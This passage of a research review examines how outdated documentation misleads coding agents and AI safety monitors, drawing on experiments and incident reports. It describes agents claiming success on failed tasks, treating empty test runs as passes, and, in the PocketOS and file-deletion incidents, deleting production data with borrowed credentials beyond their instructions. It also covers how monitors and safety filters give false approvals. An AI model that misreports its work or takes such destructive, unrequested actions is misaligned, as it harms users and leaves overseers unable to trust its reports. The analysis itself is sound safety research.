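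The researchers then prepared 22 bug-fixing tasks, mostly by planting small bugs that each project's own tests could catch. Claude Code received only a bug report and the project, whose context file contained either the outdated line, a corrected line or no such line. Everything else stayed the same. With two models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and five to seven repeats, this came to 732 runs. The table shows how often the agent ran, read or wrote something at the old path:

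| Line in the context file | Outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The difference between the projects came mainly from the tasks. Every fix in pyflow ends with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the documented command. In aghub, when the bug report named only the general area, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave the function's current module. The cog tasks never required the file that the outdated line named, so the zero result for cog doesn't show that agents ignore outdated locations in general.

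The agents cited the context file before first using the old path in only 2 of 133 runs, so anyone reading the record afterwards would have trouble tracing the detour to the document.

#### A test run with no tests

The old pyflow command names a folder that no longer exists, so the test program finds nothing to run and exits with an error. But the agents usually passed its output through `tail` or `head`, which print only part of a text. By default, the shell reports the status of the last program in such a chain, so it reported success because `tail` had worked.

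In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The printed output showed that no tests had run, but in 16 runs Haiku had also suppressed the error messages.

With the outdated command, the agents still fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, as often as with the corrected one. Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort the researchers detected, and they treat it as exploratory. Checking only the finished code would not have shown any effect of the outdated command.

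#### Recovery without repair

Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 reached the right place, typically within two calls and mostly by searching the project. Only 21 mentioned the outdated line in the final report. Sonnet mentioned it in 17 of the 20 pyflow runs where the bug report named the function, and in none of the 20 where it didn't. In the first group, Sonnet usually ran into the bad command while checking its fix, and in the second, while reproducing the bug. A failed command may have seemed less worth reporting at that earlier stage.

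No agent corrected the context file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would load the same errors. None suggested correcting the outdated line either. The agents may have been staying within the task, since the bug reports didn't include a request to update the file. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file in its final report, and often added that it had left the file alone because the file was not part of the bug.

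Correcting the line worked best. Deleting it left agents guessing, and in aghub they guessed the old folder in a quarter of runs. Deletion also saved Sonnet no effort in pyflow, where it still needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues propose safeguards they did not test. Software that loads a context file could flag paths that don't exist, a shell setting called `pipefail` could stop `tail` from hiding an error, and agents could treat "no tests ran" as a failure.

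### Coding rules that contradict the code

An outdated coding rule may never cause an error, whereas a wrong path eventually will. If CLAUDE.md tells agents to report messages with `print` and the project has since switched to a logging library, code that uses either one will run.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tests this kind of conflict in 40 small Python projects. In each project, the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the context file asked for another. The researchers wrote these conflicts for the experiment, so no file had actually gone stale. An agent then added a feature, which involved four or five choices between the code's convention and the file's. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each worked on every project twice.

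The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. One reply listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex mentioned a conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

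Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, possibly because it was more careful where mistakes do more harm. It may also have just followed its own preferences. The researchers had each convention appear on both sides, so an agent that always stored money in its own preferred way would match the file about half the time.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had found the same tendency a few months earlier. Their agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, including trials where the standard demanded the worse practice, such as dividing sums of money as floating-point numbers, which introduces rounding errors. In a further test, the researchers counted how often agents chose the better practice when the existing code already used it:

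| What the agent had | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|
| Code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Code only | 33% |
| Code and a standard that demanded the worse practice | 0% |

Models therefore did worse with a wrong standard than with none, although they also did poorly with none. As with the paths, correcting the text worked much better than deleting it.

#### One sentence that reversed the result

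The 40-project study also tested a remedy, a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and existing code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. The share of runs that passed their tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

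The paper attributes both results to how agents receive text. They receive a context file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. A line such as "use `print`" still ranks as an instruction after it stops being true.

This is plausible, but the remedy is a weak test of it. Agents that obey explicit instructions, whatever their reason, would also obey a sentence telling them which source to prefer. A better test would present the same outdated rule as tool output and see whether agents still followed it.

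#### When the sentence would do harm

In all 40 projects, the file was out of date rather than the code, so the sentence always pointed to the right answer. In Mohammadi and colleagues' original setup, the document was better than the code. The written standard asked for whole cents and timestamps with a time zone, while the code used floating-point division and timestamps without one. Agents wrote the better code because they followed the document. With the sentence in place, they would presumably have copied the worse code.

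Ghimire and Damian's broken dependency rules show that such cases occur in real projects. One project was removing an interface library, and an agent told to follow the existing code would have found many old imports to imitate.

The sentence would be most dangerous with rules about access and data, where an agent could treat one existing violation as permission for the next. Violations could also spread by themselves, because an agent's mistake in one session becomes "existing code" in the next.

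The study of the 40 projects distinguishes rules for the agent, such as running the tests before each commit, from descriptions of the code, which a model could check. But teams often phrase both as commands. I would keep asking the model to report inconsistencies in every case, and have it prefer existing code only on matters of style. Whoever reads the report can then decide whether the document or the code is wrong.

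### Agents that remember an older version of a tool

The outdated record can also be the agent's own memory. In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, one calendar version stored participants in a field called `attendees` and the other in `guests`. The agent first completed a task on one version. It then did a similar task on the same version (valid experience) or the other (outdated experience). A control group did only the second task.

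The services accepted outdated calls without returning an error. If an agent wrote `attendees` when the field was now `guests`, the calendar returned a confirmation that it had accepted the call, but saved the event without participants. The agent could always search the current documentation or look up the saved event.

In one part of the experiment, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it described priority as a number from 1 to 4 but didn't specify whether 1 or 4 was the highest. Across six models, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, because they often guessed the meaning correctly. Agents with valid experience succeeded in 100% of tasks, and those with outdated experience in 23%.

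When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49%. The 49% was for cases where the agent's tool definition already listed the new field or value. One model detected that a field had disappeared from the definition but still used it, with the reasoning that "the tool accepted duration_minutes before".

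Of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, 347 ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 92% of failed runs ended this way.

Experience seems to have harmed the agents mainly by stopping them from checking. Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, but at most 6% of those with experience searched before their first change, whether the experience was valid or not. Success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Written notes did less damage than the full conversation, but they also preserved the old usage.

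#### Remedies for outdated experience

Xu and colleagues tried several additions, all with agents whose experience was outdated:

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
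| Same instruction in the task message | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself in the task message | 99% | Not tested | 2.9 |
| Service returns the saved record after each change | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |

Announcing the change barely helped. The effect of pointing agents to the documentation depended on where the instruction appeared. When it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), 98% of agents searched during the first task, but only 4% did during the second, when the answer had changed. When it was in the task message, it worked almost perfectly, provided the documentation contained the answer. If the documentation didn't contain the answer, every agent searched and nearly all still made the old mistake.

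Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much in both settings, because it doesn't depend on the documentation. But with incomplete documentation it took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents whose experience was valid. Having the service return the saved record took fewer calls but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 failures that remained, the agent received a record with the wrong contents and did nothing about it.

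Results varied widely between models. With complete documentation and an up-to-date tool definition, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and succeeded in all its runs, while MiniMax-M3 never read back a change and succeeded in 5% of its runs. The six models were mostly small, fast ones, and the services were artificial, so the exact rates may not apply to leading agents. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a read-back step, success with outdated experience rose to 88% because agents copied the step. Experiments that use invented histories could therefore miss most of the problem.

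### The closest tests of monitors

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, come closest to testing monitors on a mismatch between documentation and code. They took 100 Python projects with detailed documents and made five changes to each project's code so that it no longer did what the document described. Every existing test still passed. Eight models, acting as monitors, received the document and the code and had to find the changes.

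Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 1. Scores for explaining what had changed ranged from 0.13 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 0.69 for Kimi K3. Claude Sonnet 5, the default model for Claude Code's monitor, scored 0.22. A method that first organised the evidence in the code into a graph raised its score to 0.27 and Kimi K3's to 0.73. These results suggest that monitors can miss many mismatches even when given both the document and the code. In this experiment, however, the document was right and the code was wrong, and the models wrote reports instead of allowing or blocking an action.

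A few experiments on safety filters changed the written policy instead. *LPG* (2026) took content that violated a policy and deleted only the rule it violated. The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for the small model Qwen3-4B, in 82% for a version that reasons before answering, and in 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model built for such checks. The paper counts the change as correct, since the rule no longer exists. If the rule still applied and was only missing from an outdated document, each of those verdicts would be a false approval. When the whole policy was removed, the models mostly defaulted to "safe".

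The reasoning model was better at following the policy, so gaps in the policy affected it more. Developers are now training filters to follow the current text more closely. *SingGuard* (2026) edits the rules in its training examples and changes the correct verdicts to match, so that the model can't rely on a fixed definition of what is unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does something similar for images, because existing filters often recognised risky content but didn't follow a changed policy. This training makes sense when the policy is right, but it also removes some of the resistance to the written policy that might protect a system when the policy is wrong.

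How a model reacts to a false reference also depends on what it already knows. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models grade answers against a reference answer that was sometimes replaced with a false one. On science questions, GPT-4o graded according to the reference in 98.5% of cases when it was true, but only 49.8% when it was a randomly chosen false one. GPT-5's rate fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what a model already believed, and it was smaller for obscure names than for famous ones.

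A model can reject a false claim about a famous scientist because it learned about the scientist in training, but its training didn't cover which database serves the shop's customers. It would probably accept a false statement about `shop-staging` even more readily than models accepted false claims about obscure names.

### Which findings should carry over to monitors?

Monitors probably also tend to follow a document over contradicting evidence, and the tendency may be stronger in them than in the agents in these experiments. Those agents could open the code and often did, but Claude Code's monitor receives few tool results, so it usually has nothing to check the document against. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, adding a single document changed many of a filter's judgments, and adding further documents changed few more.

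The effect of an outdated document on a monitor should also depend on the task. Agents ignored an outdated location that they didn't need for any task, and an outdated claim can change a monitor's verdict only if it is relevant to the proposed action.

Recovery is the finding least likely to carry over to monitors. Agents recovered from wrong paths in 130 of 133 runs because the folder wasn't there and they could look for another. But a monitor gives its verdict before the action runs. If it approves the deletion of `shop-staging`, the deletion succeeds without an error to show that the label was wrong. The monitor is more like the agents whose calendar accepted every call. Those agents nearly always believed they had succeeded.

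For the same reason, the best remedy in *Experience Rot* comes too late for a monitor. Reading back the saved record lets an agent repair a calendar entry, but it can't restore a deleted database. The equivalent for a monitor is to check the live system before deciding. The failure of the other main remedy is more directly relevant to monitors, because telling a monitor to consult its documents can't help when they are wrong or lack the needed information.

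It is less clear whether experience also harms monitors. A monitor that judges each action afresh doesn't build up habits as those agents did. But Codex's monitor sees a transcript with earlier tool calls, and Claude Code's setup command drafts trust entries partly from recent sessions. A monitor could therefore treat a past approval as evidence for the next one, even after the system has changed.

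The same model may also behave differently as an agent and as a monitor. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studies models whose explicit safety judgments don't control what they do as agents. A model that follows an outdated file while writing code might be more suspicious, or even too suspicious, when its only job is to judge. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models that check code against a description tend to criticise correct code, and more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If the description were outdated, some of those objections would become false blocks.

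Claude Code tends to mention a conflict and then follow the file anyway, which would be a problem in a monitor. Users may read an agent's remark in its final reply, but people have little reason to read a monitor's explanation when it allows an action, so a doubt recorded there would change nothing. The monitor would have to pass the action to a person instead. Models differ widely in how readily they take the comparable step of reporting that they cannot proceed. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required, Claude Opus reported this in all 8 runs, while GPT-5 in Codex never did and produced confident wrong work instead.

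If models rank instructions above tool output, giving a monitor live data may not be enough. Its rules and descriptions of the infrastructure arrive as instructions, while a list of current database connections would arrive as tool output. A monitor could read that customers are using `shop-staging`, note the conflict with the label, and approve the deletion anyway, unless its instructions specify which source to trust about the system's current state.

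## What have real incidents shown?

Outdated documents have contributed to real damage, but none of the public accounts discussed here traces a monitor's wrong verdict to one. Of the five main incidents, only two involved an outdated document, and in one of those the document made the loss worse but didn't cause it.

| Incident | What was wrong | Kind of fault | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
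| Amazon, March 2026 | An internal wiki | Outdated document | An AI tool, then an engineer |
| Supabase and Prisma, July 2026 | The live database stood in for a disposable one, and the migration files lacked two tables | Wrong label, plus an outdated document | An agent and the database tool |
| Grigorev's course site, early 2026 | The owner's belief about which file was in a folder | Outdated belief (the file itself was correct) | The owner, who approved the deletion |
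| File deletion, September 2026 | A test "mirror" contained links to live files | Wrong label | An agent |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An assumption that a deletion would affect only staging | Unchecked guess, plus excessive permissions | An agent |

### Amazon's outdated wiki

According to Amazon, one of several outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon hasn't published the wiki page or explained what was wrong with it. Since the tool inferred the advice, the page may not have contained it, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the error. Amazon attributes the outage to a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far.

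Amazon issued the statement to dispute reporting by the Financial Times, which Roytburg (2026) relays in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting to discuss them. CNBC also reported that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

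Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change made on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if a person writes all the code. Amazon's denial also covers only one week's outages, while the deleted phrase referred to a period of months. Other cases like the wiki may have occurred in those months, but the reporting doesn't connect any other incident with an outdated document.

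Comparing the relevant part of the wiki with the live service would have exposed the error. A simpler check, such as looking at the page's age, might have been enough, but Amazon hasn't released the details needed to tell.

### A live database used as a disposable one

Prisma is a tool that developers use to change the structure of a database. A project keeps a folder of migration files, which contain the commands for building that structure step by step. Prisma 7 and earlier versions replay these files in a second, disposable "shadow database" to work out what structure they produce. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking.

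In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url`. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post, Prisma then reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the structure from the migrations folder, but the folder was out of date and didn't include two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so they did not come back. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

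The option caused the wipe. Prisma treats whatever address follows it as disposable, so the option works as a label, and this label was wrong from the moment the agent applied it. The outdated folder was not the cause, because with current migration files the developer would have lost the same data and got back two more empty tables.

Each error needed a different check. Software could have caught the wrong label by comparing the shadow address with the live database's address and refusing to continue if they matched. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both, but that warning depended on someone reading and following it. Prisma's drift check could have caught the outdated folder. It replays the migration files and compares the result with the development database, so it would have revealed the two missing tables if that database had the same structure as the live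 one.

But the drift check also needs a shadow database. The command that wiped the site's data was a comparison meant to find a mismatch. A monitor that treated `diff` as read-only could easily have allowed it.

People make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi asked for help on a hosting company's forum after running the command by hand on a production database. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps reported a similar loss on the same forum and did not mention an agent.

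Madden describes another case in which a settings file pointed at production. An agent that was supposed to change one field dropped 87 tables, and the tool didn't check which database it was using. Here too, the description of the environment was wrong, though Madden doesn't say whether the setting had once been right.

### Grigorev's missing state file

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, tells his own story in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was using Claude Code with Terraform, which records the resources it has created in a state file. According to Tom's Hardware, he wanted a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to share the first site's infrastructure. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he decided not to.

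Grigorev was working on a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing site and planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. Because he had turned off permission prompts, Claude began creating them before he could react. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him a list first.

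Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the real state file from the old computer in a zip archive. Claude unpacked it into the folder where Terraform was running, and he didn't notice. Claude then suggested running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, instead of removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev agreed, and the command deleted the production database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy and made it available to him about 24 hours later.

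The missing state file led to the duplicates, but it did not cause the deletion. `destroy` reached production because the file was by then correct and included the course site. If the file had still listed only the duplicates, the command would have removed those and left the site running. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake that confused the automation about what was "real". That explains the duplicates better than the deletion, because by then it was the person who was confused.

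A comment on alexeyondata, apparently by Grigorev, confirms this. When a reader asked whether the deletion would still have happened with an extra check before sensitive operations, the commenter replied "most likely", because he had seen the `destroy` command and "was fine with it", unaware that the state files had changed. This approval, given by a person rather than an AI monitor, is the clearest false approval in any of these incidents.

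The useful check would have been a list of what `destroy` was about to delete, like the one Grigorev had requested earlier in the clean-up. A freshness check on the state file would have found nothing wrong.

### A test copy with links to the real files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the incident. Claude Code's instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment called the "mirror", which was supposed to be a separate copy.

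The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. While cleaning up, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. The other 48,218 were live files, and the agent also destroyed the Git history needed to restore them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds.

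The folder name "mirror" was misleading but not stale, since none of the reports suggests that the folder had ever been fully separate. Windows can show which folders are junctions and where they lead, and checking this before the deletion would have exposed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent similarly mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

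### PocketOS and the overpowered token

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

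The agent needed an API token, a secret key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions anywhere in the account. Crane had not asked the agent to delete anything, but it sent a single command that deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. This explanation fits the events, but the agent gave it when Crane demanded one, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

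No account shows that the agent relied on an outdated document. Railway's documentation correctly warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the agent hadn't read the documentation on volumes. The token's stated purpose was also PocketOS's actual reason for making it, but it was a mistake to treat that purpose as a limit on what the token could do. It would have helped to check the live system for which environments used the volume and what permissions the token had.

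Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. A token for staging alone would presumably have protected production. But he describes limits on where these tokens work, not on which operations they allow, so Crane's complaint about operations seems to stand.

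Deletion also worked differently in Railway's dashboard, where it took effect only after 48 hours, than in its API, where it was immediate. Anyone who described Railway's deletions as reversible, based on the dashboard, would have been wrong about the API command the agent used. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

### What part did monitors play?

Automated monitors hardly appear in these accounts. Grigorev had turned off permission prompts, and Antipov reports that the agent in the Supabase case could run dangerous commands without manual confirmation. At Amazon, the engineer who followed the advice was also the reviewer.

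Crane argues that Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions failed, but he doesn't show that a guardrail reviewed the deletion and allowed it. The written rule the agent admitted breaking was about destructive Git commands, so even a strict reader might not have applied it to Railway.

The CyberSec Guru describes a case closer to a monitor's error, in which a Claude Code agent noticed that files were vanishing and tried to stop its own deletion script. Guardrails apparently hindered it, and the script ran for four minutes. If this is accurate, the guardrails wrongly blocked the agent and caused harm, but nothing connects the error with an outdated document.

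Nobody has tested Claude Code's current monitor on these incidents, but it would probably have handled some better than others. Its default rule against deleting data that the user hasn't named should have stopped the PocketOS deletion. But Grigorev had agreed to `terraform destroy`, so the monitor might have allowed it. The monitor would have received the command that unpacked the archive, but not the contents of the state file. In the September case, it would have received a command to clean up a test folder, but not the folder listing that could have revealed the junctions.

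There is no confirmed case of outdated documents misleading a monitor. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people who investigate the damage will probably look at the agent first.

### The limits of self-reported cases

Most of these incidents are known from only one person's account, even when several outlets cover them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of the Supabase case: the developer's Reddit post and two blog posts about it. One of the blogs dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had already covered it on 30 July. For the September deletion, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises a TechRadar report based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

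Early accounts of an incident can also go out of date. Crane wrote that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) repeated this on 30 April. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

Many of these accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane blames two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, while Railway was defending its product. Madden's post promotes a new version of Prisma that doesn't use a shadow database. Amazon was answering bad publicity, and an old wiki page may be a less embarrassing explanation than careless use of AI. The accounts may still be true, but outsiders can't check most of them against logs.

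Selection bias is a bigger problem for estimating how often such incidents happen. People are more likely to publicise a deleted database than a harmless action that a monitor blocked, and nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without damage. Incidents also get more attention when an AI agent is involved. The two forum users who wiped their databases with the same Prisma command wrote ordinary support requests, but when an agent made the mistake, it became a news story.

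Incidents caused by outdated documents may also be undercounted. The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested rarely cited the context file before following an outdated line in it, so an investigator might reasonably record such an incident as the agent's mistake.

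## How can outdated documents be found and corrected?

The method that takes the least work is to search the documents for names that no longer appear in the code. This catches references to renamed functions and moved files but misses any false sentence whose names still exist. Language models can compare what a sentence means with what the code does, but in the one test against known errors in a working repository, the best model found only about half of them in a single pass. No method measured so far finds nearly all the errors in real documents. Most methods also compare text with code, while a monitor often needs to know how people are using a system.

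### Searching for names that have vanished

DOCER, the tool that Tan and colleagues used to count outdated references, works in four steps:

1. It extracts everything in the document that looks like code. One text pattern finds names such as `ArrayList<String>`, and another finds text that the author formatted as code.
2. It counts exact matches for each name in the code as it stood when somebody last edited the document.
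3. It counts the matches in the current code.
4. It flags the name if the first count is above zero and the second is zero.

In Google's logging library glog, for example, an installation page mentioned `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` and `fPIC`. When the page was last edited, the code contained the first name once and the second 21 times. Later the code contained neither, so DOCER flagged both, and the maintainers deleted the page. Code rarely contains its own file paths, so DOCER also counts a path in the documentation as a match if a file exists there.

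In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned DOCER into a check that runs on every pull request (a proposed change to the code). In their demonstration, a pull request removes the functions `subtract` and `divide` from a small program and adds `power`. The tool warns that the README still lists the removed functions. It doesn't mention that the README lacks `power`, because it looks only for names that have disappeared from the code. Developers can use an exclusion list to suppress recurring false alarms, such as old names in a change log.

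About two thirds of the flags that Treude and Baltes inspected in context files were genuine. Nobody has measured how many outdated references DOCER misses, but its fourth step can't catch names that were never in the code, because it looks for names that have disappeared. Treude and Baltes's version set aside 11,406 of 29,454 extracted names because the code didn't contain them at the time of the file's first version. Most were probably ordinary words, but any path that was wrong when written would be among them. Ghimire and Damian found that more than half of the wrong paths in context files had been wrong when written. They looked for each path in the current repository, which finds those errors too but produces more false alarms.

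Neither check would have helped the shop, where `shop-staging` still exists under that name.

### Warnings when the code changes

Another approach is to check whether a document should have been updated when the code changed. The developer in *Codified Context* kept 34 specification documents for a 108,000-line program, along with a table listing each subsystem's source files. At the start of every session, a script read the recent commits and warned the agent if a subsystem's files had changed but its specification hadn't.

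This detector can catch a change in behaviour that leaves every name unchanged. However, any edit to the specification, even a corrected typo, presumably stops it from raising a warning, and it can't detect changes outside the repository. The paper gives no accuracy figures. The developer still spent one to two hours a week on upkeep, including a review of all the documents every two weeks.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a stricter variant in which a document stores a hash of the source material it covers. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes whenever the text does. Correcting a typo in the document doesn't hide a change in the source, as long as nobody updates the stored hash at the same time.

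Both variants detect changes, but most changes leave the documentation correct. According to *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026), fewer than 1% of pull requests include documentation updates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pull requests make a document outdated, and a detector catches 9 of them but also raises an alarm on 10% of the rest. It produces 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct, and people would soon stop reading them.

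The table that connects code with documents can also be too small. The Amazon system in *Mind the Gap* monitored 18 code packages and had 21 documents in its table. This part of the system recorded no outdated text in 43 days. Nothing may have gone out of date, but it could not check packages that were missing from the table.

#### Using models to sort the warnings

*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) uses language models to reduce false alarms. One model discards commits that are unlikely to affect the documentation. One agent then compares the documentation with the rest of the repository, and another compares it with outside facts, such as the current version of a library. A final model rejects weak or duplicate alarms.

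In one case, a Linux kernel developer had renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but a guide still gave the old name. DOCER would probably have missed this because `mmap` still appeared in the code as the name of a common operation.

READU found 244 real errors across 6,000 recent commits to six popular projects, and 75% of its alarms were correct. Codex's code review, the strongest alternative in the test, found about a quarter as many errors. READU took less than a minute and cost less than one cent per commit on average. Baek and colleagues did not measure how many errors it missed, since that would have required a complete list of the errors.

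READU also doesn't report errors older than the commit. In the AutoGPT project, a README allowed version 16.10 of Node.js although the code required version 22. One agent flagged the mismatch, but the last model rejected the alarm because the commit hadn't caused it. This keeps the alarms relevant to the developer who made the change. A team adopting such a tool would still need a separate audit to find errors already in its documentation.

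### Comparing the architecture with the code

A system diagram shows relationships between components, which a search for names can't check. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan introduced the reflexion model in 1995 to check such relationships. An engineer draws the components and the arrows between them, then assigns each part of the code to a component. A tool extracts calls and other dependencies from the code, turns them into arrows between components, and compares these with the engineer's arrows.

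Suppose the shop's drawing has three components. The website uses the order service, and the order service uses the payment service. The comparison might give this result:

| Arrow | In the drawing | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website → orders | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Website → payments | No | Yes | Divergence |
| Orders → payments | Yes | No | Absence |

The website evidently takes payments without going through the order service. The divergence is the more dangerous error for a monitor. If an agent proposes to remove the part of the payment service that only the website uses, the drawing doesn't show that this would stop customers from paying. The absence could instead lead the monitor to block a safe change to payments, because the drawing suggests that the change would affect orders.

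The engineer then corrects the drawing, the assignment or the code, and runs the comparison again. The studies at Munich Re and the four financial companies worked this way.

The comparison is mechanical, so its mistakes come from its inputs, such as code assigned to the wrong component or a written rule translated incorrectly. A tool that reads code also can't detect a connection the program makes only when it runs. If a setting determines which database the shop uses, the code is the same whichever one it is.

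### Turning rules into tests

Once a rule is precise enough for software to check, a team can run it as a test on every change. ArchUnit, a library for Java programs, lets developers write such rules in code:

`noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..website..").should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..payments..")`

If someone adds a forbidden dependency, the test fails, and the team can refuse to merge the change. ArchUnit can also store existing violations and fail only on new ones, which suits projects that are phasing out an old library.

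The same idea works for facts other than dependencies. The shop could have a test that fails if the settings of any customer-facing service point to a database labelled "staging". That test would have failed during the migration if the connection settings were in the repository and not only on the server.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports how such checks worked in daily use. The author kept job applications, study notes and deadlines in one repository that three AI tools edited, and recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all within six weeks. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures (40.7%). But 35 of those were found on a single day, when the author ran two full audits. Without that day, the share is 13 of 83, or 16%, so the 40.7% partly reflects how thoroughly the author searched.

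Each new check stopped one kind of outdated text, but another kind appeared within one to nine days. Wrong counts of the agents' skill files appeared after the check for files that must change together, and references to scripts that no longer existed appeared after the check for wrong counts.

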